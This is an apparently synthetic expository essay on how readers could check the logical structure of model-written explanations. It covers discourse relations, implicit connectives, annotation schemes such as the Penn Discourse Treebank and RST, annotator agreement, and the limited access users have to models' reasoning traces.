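# Whether readers can verify the logical structure of long model-generated explanations

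## What checking an explanation's logical structure involves

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons for their answers. To check those reasons, a reader has to find out whether each statement is true and whether the statements support the conclusion. The way the statements support one another and the conclusion is the explanation's logical structure, and a reader can check every fact without examining it.

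Here is an invented explanation, of the kind a model might give to someone who asks what sort of animal a whale is:

> (1) Whales live in the sea, but they are not fish. (2) A whale has lungs and no gills. (3) It drowns if it stays under water for too long. (4) Whales therefore come to the surface to breathe. (5) Whales are mammals.

All five sentences are true and would pass a fact-check, but the last does not follow from the others. Sea turtles also live in the sea, are not fish, have lungs and no gills, drown if they stay under too long and come to the surface to breathe, yet they are reptiles. The explanation leaves out what makes a whale a mammal, such as feeding its young on milk.

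A *discourse relation* is the relation that a text presents between two stretches of it, such as cause, contrast, condition or conclusion. A *connective* is a word or phrase that marks such a relation, such as "but" in sentence 1, "if" in sentence 3 and "therefore" in sentence 4. A relation with a connective is *explicit*, and one without is *implicit*. The relation between sentences 2 and 3 is implicit, but most readers will infer that the whale drowns because it has no gills. Sentence 5 has no connective either, and a reader who takes it as the conclusion has mentally added a "so". A *link* is a single relation between two particular steps, such as the one between sentences 4 and 5.

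A link has *support* when the earlier statements give good reason to accept the later one. Often they do so only when combined with an unstated general premise. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), called this premise the *warrant* because it justifies the step from the stated reason to the conclusion. In his best-known example, the reason is that Harry was born in Bermuda, the conclusion is that Harry is presumably a British subject, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda generally are. As the word "generally" indicates, a warrant can have exceptions and still make the reason a good one. Support is therefore a weaker requirement than logical validity, which requires that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true.

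The step from sentence 2 to sentence 3 relies on the warrant that an animal with lungs and no gills generally cannot get enough oxygen from water to stay alive. There are exceptions, such as frogs, which also take in oxygen through the skin, but the warrant still gives good reason to expect that a whale will drown, and almost everyone will supply it without noticing. The step from sentence 4 to sentence 5 needs something like "sea animals that come up to breathe are mammals", and turtles, sea snakes and penguins are all counterexamples. Neither step has a connective or a stated warrant, so the two look the same on the page, which is why unstated premises have long troubled people who study argument.

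### Three questions about one link

A reader can ask of any link which relation the text presents, whether the inference is supported, and whether the model's computation depended on the earlier step. These questions are easy to confuse, and the link between sentences 4 and 5 illustrates how their answers can differ.

Most readers will take sentence 5 as a conclusion, and that seems the better reading, since the sentence answers the question of what sort of animal a whale is. But it could also be read as one more fact about whales, in which case the text contains no bad inference there, but doesn't explain why whales are mammals either. A critic therefore has to settle whether sentence 5 is a conclusion before objecting to the inference. If the model had written "So whales are mammals", the relation would be explicit, though the inference would be just as bad.

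Whether the inference has support depends on facts about whales, turtles and other animals, not on who or what wrote the sentences, or how.

The question about computation concerns the model itself. *Causal dependence* holds when removing or masking an earlier step would change what the model writes later. Suppose an experimenter deletes sentences 2 to 4 and has the model continue from sentence 1. It will very likely still write that whales are mammals, since its training text will have contained that fact many times. Then the text presents a conclusion, the conclusion lacks support, and the model did not depend on the stated reasons. A weaker model might instead infer "mammal" from "comes up to breathe", and its answer would change if sentence 4 were deleted. That link has causal dependence but no support. The reverse also happens, when a model writes a flawless argument for an answer it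 would have given without one. Distinguishing these cases requires experiments on the model, because they can look the same in the text.

### Which text the reader has

"The model's explanation" can mean the explanation that the model writes for the reader, together with its answer or after it. It can also mean the *reasoning trace* (or chain of thought), which is the text that many current models generate before the final answer, or a summary of that trace. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, similarly distinguish the trace from the form in which users see it, and they do not treat even the trace as a faithful record of what the model computed.

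Users of the leading commercial models usually do not get the raw reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, stated in late November 2026 that no setting returns it. Developers can get a summary, but on recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 they must switch it on. Some models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts the reasoning to hinder distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's output.

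OpenAI had the same policy in November 2026, when its recommended model was GPT-6.2 Astra. Its API, the interface through which outside software uses the model, returned no reasoning text. According to the June 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers receive a summary of the reasoning only if they request one. Google described much the same arrangement in September 2026 for its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. An application built on any of these models can't show its users more of the reasoning than its developer receives.

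OpenAI's gpt-oss models are an exception. Anyone can download their weights, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that they write the chain of thought to a separate channel, which whoever runs the model can read. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, and its *Reasoning Tokens* reports that most models and providers return "reasoning tokens" of some kind (tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write). That label can cover both raw text and summaries, so the report does not show how many people can read a real trace.

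A summary of a model's reasoning is hard to check. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it, so a sentence in the summary can at best report a step that contributed to the answer. A "therefore" in the summary may come from the reasoning trace or from the summarising model, and a step that seems to be missing may have been in the trace.

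Developers' sample summaries vary widely in style. Anthropic's guide prints one for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It gives the name of the method (Euclid's algorithm), three lines of division and the result, 21, with no connectives. The reasoning is sound, but the reader must supply the warrant, which is that the last remainder above zero is the greatest common divisor. OpenAI's sample, on the capital of France, is a chatty paragraph that contains a "so" and a "but" and is mostly about how charming the reply should be. A reader can't tell from either sample which links the underlying trace contained. Google nonetheless advises developers to study the summaries to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion", which is hard to do from a summary.

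Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports a warning from OpenAI that on longer tasks the model can carry abbreviations and shorthand from its reasoning into the final answer. Readers who haven't seen the reasoning can't look up what these mean. Even the reasoning trace may not include every step. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers found that its newer models increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. Most users of the leading commercial models can check only the explanation in the answer, perhaps with a summary beside it, and few ever see the kind of raw trace studied in experiments.

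### Why a correct answer does not settle the matter

A correct answer does not show that the reasoning behind it is valid. For example, a model can correctly conclude that whales are mammals from an invalid argument.

A model can reach the right answer from memory, by luck or through errors that cancel out, and give reasons that don't lead to it. A reader who relied on the reasons in the whale example would learn a rule that wrongly classifies turtles as mammals. Readers also often can't check the answer independently, which is why they wanted an explanation.

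People also often write explanations like this. Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, sampled 100 explanations from each of three collections that people wrote or assembled and that researchers use to train and test models. They translated each explanation into premises in formal logic and the answer marked as correct into a conclusion, then checked whether the premises entail the conclusion. On average, 57.66% of the explanations failed this test. The failure rate was 37.25% in e-SNLI, where a typical explanation is one sentence about why one statement follows from another. It was 61.23% in WorldTree, whose explanations of answers to school science questions average six sentences, and 74.51% in QASC, where each explanation consists of two facts from a fixed stock.

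But entailment is a stricter test than support, and the 57.66% figure overstates the problem. Of that total, 26.00 percentage points are cases where one reasonable extra premise would make the argument valid. One of these concerns bean plants. The question asks which of four traits is *not* affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation states that seed type is an inherited characteristic, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. Strictly, this leaves open whether the environment also affects inherited characteristics. Even after charitably reading the last statement as "affects only", Valentino and colleagues still need a premise to connect *changes in* the environment with the environment itself, a gap that hardly any reader would mind.

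That leaves 31.66% of the explanations. In 11.19% of all explanations the annotators found a plain logical error, such as confusing "some" with "all" or reversing an "if", and in 20.47% they could find no argument at all. The 31.66% total seems the better estimate of how often a right answer came with reasons that did not support it, though it may still be too low, because an explanation that repeats its conclusion counts as valid. The annotators also looked for explanations that fail to favour the right answer over another plausible option on the list. These made up 26.53% of the WorldTree sample and 49.02% of the QASC sample.

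The figures describe what people wrote in 2021 or earlier, so they don't measure the error rate of today's models. They show that a collection can have an answer key and still contain many bad links, and that researchers can keep using it as a standard for good explanations.

### What it takes to verify

To *verify* the links in an explanation is to tell the sound ones from the unsound ones better than chance, at a feasible cost.

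To do better than chance, a reader must flag a larger share of the unsound links (*H*) than of the sound ones (*F*). Flagging a sound link is a *false alarm*. A reader who flags every link catches every error but has *H* = *F* = 1, and a reader who flags none raises no false alarms but has *H* = *F* = 0, so neither has verified anything. A study that shows people only faulty explanations cannot establish that they can verify them, so Lim and colleagues give their participants both traces with one planted error and traces without any.

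Readers who flag unsound links at a much higher rate than sound ones may still not be much help with a long text. Suppose an explanation has 50 links, one of them unsound, and a reader catches unsound links 80% of the time and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. On average, that reader will raise 0.8 correct flags and 4.9 false alarms. About six in seven flags will be false, and someone has to check them all.

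Checking an explanation's logical structure takes a lot of work, even for experts. The annotators in the study by Valentino and colleagues were active researchers in computational semantics and language processing, and they used formal logic to check explanations of one to six sentences on average. Translating the explanations into logic took so long that it limited the sample sizes, and when two annotators classified the same explanation, they chose the same one of five categories only about 72% of the time. OpenAI says a reasoning trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Most readers are not semanticists and have limited time, and Lim and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people check a model's output only when the effort is low enough.

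## How a text signals the relation between two sentences

Readers have to work out which relation a text presents between two sentences before they can judge whether that relation holds. Linguists have labelled such relations by hand in large collections of text, both to learn what makes texts coherent and to train software that analyses them. Their labels record only which relation a text presents, so an annotator who read "Whales are mammals" as a conclusion would give it the same label as a conclusion that does follow.

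### A list of pairs

The Penn Discourse Treebank is a set of Wall Street Journal articles from 1989 in which annotators marked discourse relations one pair of text spans at a time. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, by Webber, Prasad and colleagues, sets out the rules for version 3. Where the text has a connective, annotators record the connective, its sense and the two spans it joins. Where two neighbouring sentences in a paragraph have no connective between them, annotators try inserting one. If "so" fits, for example, they record an implicit relation of result.

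Sometimes adding a connective would sound redundant because another expression already signals the relation. Liu, Aoyama and colleagues (2024) give "this causes" as an example in *GDTB*, and their treebank classifies such cases separately from explicit and implicit relations. It also has labels for adjacent sentences that are linked only by mentioning the same person or thing, and for those with no relation.

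Here is how the whale explanation might look under this scheme. The connectives in brackets are ones an annotator could insert.

| First span | Second span | Connective | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales live in the sea | they are not fish | but | concession |
| they are not fish | A whale has lungs and no gills | (because) | reason |
| A whale has lungs and no gills | It drowns if it stays under water for too long | (so) | result |
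| It drowns | it stays under water for too long | if | condition |
| It drowns if it stays under water for too long | Whales come to the surface to breathe | therefore | result |
| Whales come to the surface | to breathe | (in order) | purpose |
| Whales come to the surface to breathe | Whales are mammals | (so) or (also) | result or conjunction |

Under the rules, spans should be no longer than the relation requires, so in the last row the annotator would probably pair "Whales are mammals" with only the sentence about breathing. The list doesn't show that the last row matters more than the others, or that the passage was leading up to it.

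### A tree over the whole text

William Mann and Sandra Thompson published Rhetorical Structure Theory in 1988. It represents what a passage is leading up to. The analyst cuts the text into units of about one clause, joins neighbouring units, then joins the resulting groups until a single tree covers the whole text. In most joins, one part is the *nucleus*, which matters more to the writer's purpose, and the other is a *satellite*, which a summary could drop. Lists and some contrasts have several nuclei.

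The analyst labels each relation by the effect the writer seems to intend. *RST Signalling Corpus* (Das and Taboada, 2016) gives an example from a report on New York City bonds. One sentence states that the bonds have fallen for three weeks, and the next that some of them lost nearly a point on Friday. The label "evidence" is correct because the writer seems to offer the second sentence as support for the first, even though a one-day loss is weak evidence of a three-week decline.

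In a tree for the whale explanation, "Whales are mammals" would be the nucleus of the whole text, and the other four sentences would form a satellite that gives evidence for it. The nucleus of that satellite is "they are not fish", with "Whales live in the sea" attached as a concession and the sentences on lungs, drowning and breathing attached as evidence. The if-clause is a condition on "It drowns", and "to breathe" is the purpose of coming to the surface. If the analyst drops every satellite, "Whales are mammals" remains, which is a fair summary. But an analyst who reads that sentence as one more fact will put it in a list with the rest, and the tree will have no conclusion.

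The choice of scheme affects what a critic has to refute. In the list of pairs, the conclusion rests only on the sentence about breathing, while in the tree it rests on all four sentences, so the missing warrant can also mention lungs, gills and not being a fish. Turtles are a counterexample to the warrant under either scheme, but a better argument might need the wider set of premises for its conclusion to follow. But annotators find the upper levels of a tree harder than single pairs, so the extra information is more open to dispute.

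An ordinary tree also allows only one relation between a unit and the rest, and doesn't record which words led the analyst to choose it. For one Wall Street Journal sentence containing both "but" and "then", the tree records the order of events but not the contrast. *eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) keeps the tree and adds a secondary relation when the text has a connective that the tree doesn't account for. It also links relations to the words or layout that signal them. The paper applies this method to GUM, a collection of 213 English documents in 12 genres, from conversation to textbooks. About 13% of the connectives had no counterpart in the original trees. More than 14% of the "result" relations were secondary, so anyone using the plain trees to find conclusions and consequences would have missed about one in seven.

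### How many relations lack a connective

Liu and colleagues count 24,238 explicit and 21,781 implicit relations among the 53,628 entries in the Penn Discourse Treebank. The implicit relations in the manual's table total 49 fewer. Most of that difference may come from the January 2020 revision, which added 45, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0*.

The steps of an explanation are usually whole sentences, so the nearly even split is misleading for anyone who wants to check them. Within sentences, the manual's table has 16,905 explicit relations and 6,188 implicit ones. Between sentences, it has 7,330 explicit and 15,544 implicit, so writers left out the connective in about two-thirds of these cases.

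The true implicit share between sentences may be higher still, because the annotators skipped implicit relations across paragraph breaks (Prasad, Forbes Riley and Lee, 2017, *Towards Full Text Shallow Discourse Relation Annotation*). However, all these articles are newspaper prose. Liu and colleagues converted a later edition of GUM, with 16 genres, to the same scheme and got 7,202 explicit and 4,503 implicit relations. They attribute the lower implicit share to shorter paragraphs, which leave fewer neighbouring sentences for the scheme to pair.

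### Signals other than connectives

A text can signal a relation even when the relation is implicit. A *signal* is anything in the text that points to a relation, including connectives, repeated words, tense, layout and punctuation. Das and Taboada use the invented example "John is tall. Mary is short." It has no connective, but the two sentences share a grammatical pattern and end in opposite adjectives, and few readers will miss the contrast. A colon can introduce an explanation, a numbered list can give the order of steps, and a change from past to present tense can show that one event came after another.

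Das and Taboada took 385 Wall Street Journal articles already annotated with trees, containing 20,123 relations, and looked for every signal of each relation. More than 90% of the relations had at least one signal, and over 80% of those had one other than a connective. Zeldes and colleagues did something similar with GUM and found a signal for only 63% of relations. Academic writing had the highest share, 73.2%, although it used slightly fewer connectives per relation than GUM as a whole.

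Most of the gap between 90% and 63% seems to come from what each project counted as a signal. Zeldes and colleagues attribute it chiefly to the earlier project accepting chains of related words much more freely. In GUM, software proposed such chains using a database of word associations, and people checked them. Annotators still disagreed. In a sentence about plant pots that have holes to allow for drainage, one took "holes" and "drainage" as a signal of purpose and another did not. Das and Taboada also set out to test the hypothesis that every relation has a signal, which gave them a reason to look hard for signals.

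Neither figure measures how many relations a reader could work out from the signals. Both projects started from relations that analysts had already labelled, and then searched for words that fitted the labels. In GUM, "good" counts as a signal of evaluation when it occurs in a passage already labelled as an evaluation. A reader has to infer the relation from the words, and many signals fit several relations. For example, "whales" occurs in each of the last two sentences of the whale explanation, which shows that they share a subject but doesn't help a reader decide whether the second is a conclusion or a further fact.

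The share of relations that have a signal also varies widely by type. In GUM, 96.7% of conditions and similar relations have one, usually "if". The figure is 63.3% for causes and results, and only 41.9% for the class that Zeldes and colleagues call "explanation", which includes evidence for a claim and motives for an action. Only the class of lists, sequences and other loose combinations has a lower figure. A checker most needs to identify the relation between a claim and its evidence, but most relations in that class have no signal that the project could find.

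### What a connective leaves open

Connectives are often ambiguous. Webber and colleagues note that "since" can introduce a reason, an earlier event or both. Suppose a model explains a fault with the sentence "Since you installed the update, the server has crashed every night." The sentence may mean only that the crashes began after the update, but many readers will conclude that the update caused them. "And" is even vaguer. It is the most common connective in GUM's cause and result relations, with 221 uses compared with 167 each for "because" and "so", but it also occurs 1,701 times in lists, sequences and similar relations.

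Even "because" can signal different relations. The linguist Eve Sweetser distinguished three uses of it in *From Etymology to Pragmatics* (1990). It can give a cause, as in "The whale drowned because a net held it under." It can give a ground for believing something, as in "The whale is still alive, because I can see it breathing", though my seeing it doesn't keep it alive. And it can give a reason for speaking, as in "Is there a vet on the beach? Because this whale is in trouble."

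A reader who mistakes one use of "because" for another will raise the wrong objection. In "She has an infection, because she has a fever", the writer is offering the fever as evidence, so it would miss the point to reply that fevers don't cause infections. The right question is whether the fever is good enough evidence, and on its own it isn't, because other things cause fevers too. In "The bridge fell because a bolt had rusted", the reader usually already accepts that the bridge fell and needs to know whether the rust caused the fall.

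The annotation schemes partly reflect this distinction. GUM has one class for causes of events and another for evidence or motives. "Because" occurs 167 times in the first and 69 times in the second. Reasons for speaking are rare in newspapers. Liu and colleagues count 121 such labels among the explicit relations of the Penn Discourse Treebank, well under 1%.

"Therefore" is less ambiguous, but philosophers disagree about what a writer asserts by using it. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Paul Grice considered a speaker who calls a man an Englishman and "therefore" brave. The speaker says that the man is English and brave. The ordinary meaning of "therefore" also commits the speaker to the claim that the man's bravery follows from his being English, but Grice did not want to count this claim as part of what the speaker *says*. On his view, if the man is English and brave, the sentence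 isn't strictly false, even if his bravery doesn't follow from his being English. Grice called the extra commitment a *conventional implicature* because it comes from the conventional meaning of a word, not from the circumstances of the conversation.

In "The Myth of Conventional Implicature" (1999), Kent Bach rejected the category, partly because we readily include words like "but" when we report what someone said. In "Ann said that whales come up to breathe but are not fish", the "but" seems to belong to Ann's statement as much as the rest does. On Bach's view, a fact-checker who ignores the connective leaves out part of the content.

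The two agree that the writer is committed to the consequence, and that is enough for checking. A writer who put "therefore" before "whales are mammals" would have to defend the inference whether or not we call the sentence false. Without "therefore", the commitment is weaker. A writer who only puts the two statements side by side can add that they didn't mean the second to follow from the first, but one who wrote "therefore" would have to retract the word to say that.

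### Why writers leave connectives out

Connectives commit writers and guide readers, yet two-thirds of the links between sentences lack one. One possible reason is that readers expect causes anyway, an idea Ted Sanders proposed in 2005 as *causality by default*. In his account, readers want the most informative connection, so they try a causal one first and treat the second sentence as just another fact only if that fails. A writer can then leave out "so" or "because" at little risk.

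*Expectations from relative clauses* (Hoek, Rohde and colleagues, 2021) reports an eye-movement experiment that shows how readily readers infer causes. Certain verbs, such as "fire" and "scold", make readers expect a reason. The analysis covered 75 participants, who read sentences about a woman who fired a man. The sentences described him either as "the guy from the London office who was embezzling money" or as the guy "who was here last month", and then continued with "because" or "and so". After the uninformative clause, readers got past the word following "because" 109 milliseconds faster than the word following "and so". After the clause about embezzlement, the difference was only 64 milliseconds. Readers had evidently taken the embezzlement as the reason for the firing, although no connective marked it as one, and were less prepared for a second reason. The experiment did not test what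 makes writers leave connectives out.

John Murray's work on narrative in the 1990s suggests a different default, *continuity*. On this account, readers expect each sentence to continue in the same direction and order of events as the last, so writers need a connective mainly when the text changes direction, as with "but", or goes back in time. Both accounts predict that readers need no connective in "John pushed Max. He fell." They differ on "Max fell. John pushed him.", where the relation is causal but the events come in reverse order. Continuity predicts that "because" would help readers there, whereas causality by default predicts that they can do without it.

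A more general idea is *uniform information density*. Roger Levy and Florian Jaeger argued in 2007 that speakers try to spread information evenly, and so tend to leave out an optional word when what follows is predictable. They studied the "that" of relative clauses, as in "the whale (that) we saw". For connectives, the theory predicts that writers will drop the ones readers could have guessed. On this view, causality and continuity are two reasons a relation may be easy to guess.

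Fatemeh Torabi Asr and Vera Demberg tested these ideas on version 2 of the Penn Discourse Treebank. In *Implicitness of Discourse Relations* (2012), they found that causal and continuous relations were more often implicit than others, as both defaults predict. *Uniform Surprisal at the Level of Discourse Relations* (2015) examined negation as a local cue. "She didn't take the train" makes readers expect to hear what she did, and writers were more likely to drop "instead" from the next sentence after such a negation. This is better evidence for information density in particular, because the relation is the same with or without the negation and only its predictability changes.

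The GUM counts fit less well. For every 100 relations of contrast and concession, the four most common connectives occur about 36 times. For causes and results the figure is about 47, though both defaults predict that it should be lower than for contrast and concession. For evidence and motives it is about 14, and adding these to the causes and results gives a combined figure of 28, which does fit the prediction. The corpus evidence for causality by default therefore depends a good deal on which relations we count as causal. Continuity fits better for sequences of events, which in GUM are often marked only by the order of the sentences.

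Predictability alone can't explain which connectives writers keep, either. Deleting "if" from "It drowns if it stays under water for too long" turns the sentence into a claim that the whale does drown, so a writer has to keep the word however obvious the condition is. Writers also keep connectives they could omit. Das and Taboada's *Multiple Signals of Coherence Relations* examines cases where a connective and some other signal mark the same relation.

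All three accounts use readers' expectations to explain why a connective is missing, regardless of whether the inference has support. Readers who assume a causal or logical connection by default will also assume one before "Whales are mammals."

### Whether models write differently

Nobody appears to have published data on what share of the relations in current models' explanations are implicit. Researchers have compared other kinds of model-written text with human writing, but mostly text from older models.

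Steffen Herbold and colleagues (2023) compared argumentative essays by students and by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). The ChatGPT essays had fewer discourse markers, a category that overlaps heavily with connectives. In *Under the Surface* (2024), Das, de Langis and colleagues examined several types of model output, including ChatGPT answers, and concluded that it does not match the structural complexity of human writing. They describe their study as preliminary. In *Threads of Subtlety* (2024), Zae Myung Kim and colleagues used software to build trees in the style of Rhetorical Structure Theory and found more structural variety in texts by people than in texts by models from 2023 or earlier.

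*Do LLMs Write Like Humans?* (2025), by Alex Reinhart and colleagues, compares how GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and several versions of Llama 3 continued the openings of human texts with what the human writers had written next. The models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. An example is the second half of "The seal wore out, allowing water into the pump", where the verb "allowing" makes the relation clear. But in "The seal wore out, flooding the pump room and raising the temperature", a reader has to work out whether the worn seal or the flood raised the temperature. The Penn Discourse Treebank treats many clauses of this type as implicit relations, so the finding suggests that these models left more relations implicit inside sentences than people do. It doesn't show what happens between sentences, and the human texts were from genres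 such as news, fiction and academic prose, not answers to a user's question.

In *QUDsim* (2025), Ramya Namuduri and colleagues compared texts by the sequence of questions that their passages answer. Models reused the same sequence across topics more than human authors did. A familiar layout may make a model's explanation easier to follow, but the study compared how whole texts are organised and did not count connectives.

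Software can't yet label these relations reliably. When Zeldes and colleagues ran the best available connective detector on GUM, it missed about a fifth of the connectives, and about a tenth of the ones it flagged were wrong. Implicit relations are harder to identify, and Liu and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the Wall Street Journal did substantially worse on other genres. To get a trustworthy figure for model explanations, people would need to label at least a sample by hand.

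## How well people and models recover unmarked relations

Hand-made labels are trustworthy only if a second trained annotator, working alone, would assign much the same ones. Trained annotators often disagree about implicit relations.

### Agreement between trained annotators

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of relations to which two annotators give the same label, and it falls as the labels get finer. The Penn Discourse Treebank labels relations at three levels. The top level has four classes: temporal relations, contingency (causes, conditions and purposes), comparison, and expansion (additions, examples and details). The middle level separates causes from conditions, for instance, and the finest separates a reason from a result. The treebank's developers reported in 2008 that annotators agreed on 94% of labels at the top level, 84% at the middle one and 80% at the finest.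 These figures combine explicit and implicit relations, so they probably overstate agreement on the implicit ones.

Percentages also include agreement by luck. Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 links as "conclusion" or "further fact", and each calls 80 of them a further fact and 20 a conclusion. Both choose "further fact" for 70 links and both choose "conclusion" for 10, so they agree on 80%. But if they had handed out labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

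κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both annotators had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. The low kappa in the example reflects a real problem, because the second annotator agreed with only 10 of the 20 links that the first called conclusions, and conclusions are what a checker most needs to find.

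*Prompting Implicit Discourse Relation Annotation* (Yung, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) cites two kappas for agreement between experts on implicit relations, 0.47 on Czech newspaper text (Zikánová and colleagues, 2019) and 0.58 on TED talks (Hoek, Scholman and Sanders, 2021). By comparison, annotators of a Thai treebank that consists largely of explicit relations reached 0.84, according to a table in *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025). These projects differ in language and labels, but Hoek, Scholman and Sanders compared the two kinds of relation directly and also found higher agreement on explicit ones. They had expected agreement on relations with a vague connective to fall in between, but it did not reliably do so.

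Most studies of language models report accuracy, so the two kappas are easier to compare with their results as percentages. If labels were distributed as in the Penn treebank's usual test set, where cause alone makes up about a quarter, chance agreement would be about 15%. Kappas of 0.47 and 0.58 would then mean that two experts give the same label about 55% and 64% of the time. The conversion is rough because neither project used exactly that set of labels.

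Agreement figures for whole English collections in Li and Carenini's table range from 0.31 to above 0.9, with explicit and implicit relations combined. Annotator training accounts for some of this variation. For one collection, each annotator took part in several discussions to keep the labels consistent. This is sensible when the labels will train software, but annotators who agree after such coaching may share a convention that ordinary readers don't know.

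### Asking ten people for a connective

Untrained readers can say whether "so" or "also" fits between two sentences, though they don't know what "contingency" means. The DiscoGeM collection relies on this ability. Its first version covers English text from European Parliament proceedings, Wikipedia and literature, and ten crowdworkers labelled each implicit relation in two steps. Each worker first read two consecutive sentences and typed any linking word or phrase that seemed to fit. The worker then chose from a short list that depended on what they had typed. A worker who typed "however", which can mark either a concession or a contrast, had to choose between "despite" and "in contrast".

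The ten workers rarely agreed on one relation. Yung and colleagues used 1,252 of the items to test a language model, and counted a label only if at least two workers had chosen it. Of these items, 343 had one label, 589 had two, 282 had three and 38 had four, so 73% had more than one. Annotators of the Penn treebank could also record a second relation, but did so for only 4.9% of the implicit relations in version 3 (Costa and Kosseim, 2025, *Multi-Lingual Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Multi-Label Hierarchical Learning*). Much of this difference must come from procedure, because the Penn treebank records the label that a few trained people settled on, while DiscoGeM keeps every worker's answer.

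DiscoGeM 2.0 covers English, German, French and Czech. According to Costa and Kosseim, at least ten workers per item chose from a list with one connective for each relation, and the item's label is the average of their choices. If six of ten workers choose a connective for result and four choose one for simple addition, the label is 60% result and 40% addition.

The design of a labelling task affects which relations people choose. For *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023), Valentina Pyatkin, Frances Yung and colleagues had crowdworkers label the same 1,200 relations in two ways, by inserting connectives and by writing a question about one sentence that the other answers. They report that each method pushed workers towards certain relations. Yung and Vera Demberg (2025) later had workers relabel all of DiscoGeM 1.0 by choosing from a fixed list of connectives.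 The original workers, who could type anything, had chosen a few common relations more often, perhaps because few people think of "more specifically" until they see it on a list.

DiscoGeM 2.0 has no label that separates a reason to believe something from a cause, so neither the list nor the averaging can show that distinction. Ten workers could all choose "because" to link "The whale is alive" and "I can see it breathing", and the data would record complete agreement on a cause, even though the second sentence is evidence for the first.

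### Mistakes, or several relations at once

Votes may split because some workers chose the wrong label. Crowdworkers hurry and misread, and a rule that accepts any label with at least two of ten votes lets many mistakes through. Suppose every item has exactly one correct relation, and each worker misses it a quarter of the time, choosing at random among five wrong ones. About 38% of items would still end up with a second label. That is roughly half the share in DiscoGeM, so errors at this rate could produce much of the spread but not all. A higher error rate could account for more.

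The other explanation is that several relations often hold at once. Either "specifically" or "because" could join "The valve is unreliable" and "It jammed on four of ten test runs," since the second sentence gives both details of the unreliability and a reason to believe in it. In *Examples and Specifications that Prove a Point* (2017), Scholman and Demberg noted that annotators often disagree over such pairs, and concluded from a crowdsourced study that an example or a detail can both illustrate a claim and argue for it.

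The crowd's majority choice also doesn't look careless. Yung and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.55 between the combined crowd labels and expert ones, about as high as the kappas between experts. But combining ten answers may cancel out individual slips, so this agreement is weak evidence of how reliable any one worker is. A better test would be to give the same items to a second group of ten. Random errors would scatter differently, while a real double meaning should produce a similar split. Shared misreadings would also recur, so even this test couldn't fully separate errors from real double meanings.

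Each explanation is probably right for some items, but whether the readings are compatible matters more to a checker. They are compatible in the valve example, so a reader who chose only "specifically" can still ask whether four failures in ten are good evidence of unreliability. But if five readers in ten put "so" before "Whales are mammals" and five put "also", only those who chose "so" will look for a warrant.

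### What the writer intended

Two annotators may agree on a relation and both be wrong about what the writer intended. If readers supply causal or logical links by default, both may put "so" before "Whales are mammals" when the writer was only adding a fact. Their agreement would raise kappa, which measures only whether annotators interpret the text alike. Showing that they recovered the intended relation would require independent evidence of the writer's intention.

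A researcher could ask human authors to fill in the missing connectives soon after writing, then compare their choices with those of readers. The authors' answers would be fallible. People forget what they meant, or never settled on one relation, and an author who has just heard an objection has a motive to choose whichever reading is easier to defend. Still, human authors write for some purpose and can often say what it was.

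What "intended" means is less clear when a model wrote the text. Grice argued in "Meaning" (1957) that a speaker means something by trying to produce an effect in an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognize that intention. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions of this kind. Even if they do, we still need a way to find out what the intention was.

A reader can ask the model how two statements are related, but the reply is a new piece of text, and its plausibility is only weak evidence that it is right. In *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs*, Wang and Wu (2026) gave the model Qwen-long pairs of text spans from the Penn treebank, along with the relation label that annotators had chosen for each pair, and had it explain why that relation held. Human raters gave 1,000 of these explanations an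 average of 4.53 out of 5. This shows that a model can write a good justification for a relation that someone else has picked, but the labels were mostly reasonable, so good justifications were available. Wang and Wu did not ask for explanations of deliberately wrong labels, which would show how far a fluent justification can be trusted.

A researcher with access to the model's weights could instead compare the probabilities it assigned to "so" and "also" as the first word of the sentence. But a high probability for "so" might mean only that final sentences often begin with it. "Intended" could also refer to whatever the model's computation relied on, which is the question of causal dependence.

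The most useful standard for checking an explanation is the relation that a competent reader would take the text to present, given its wording and the question it answers. We already read anonymous instructions and documents drafted by committees this way. Readers will act on the relation they take the text to present, so that relation has to be correct. If competent readers divide evenly between two readings, it seems fair to call the text ambiguous, and the checker has to assess both.

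### How language models compare

Researchers test models on the same labelled relations, usually by giving them two spans of text and a list of labels. Some tests use a general-purpose model with only a written prompt, while others use a model, often much smaller, trained on thousands of labelled relations. The table shows the percentage of test items for which each model gave the annotators' label.

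| Relations tested | Number of labels | Prompted model | Best trained system | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, English news | 4 | ChatGPT, 50% | 73% | Wang and Wu |
| Implicit, English news | 14 | GPT-4, 37% | 68% | Yung and colleagues |
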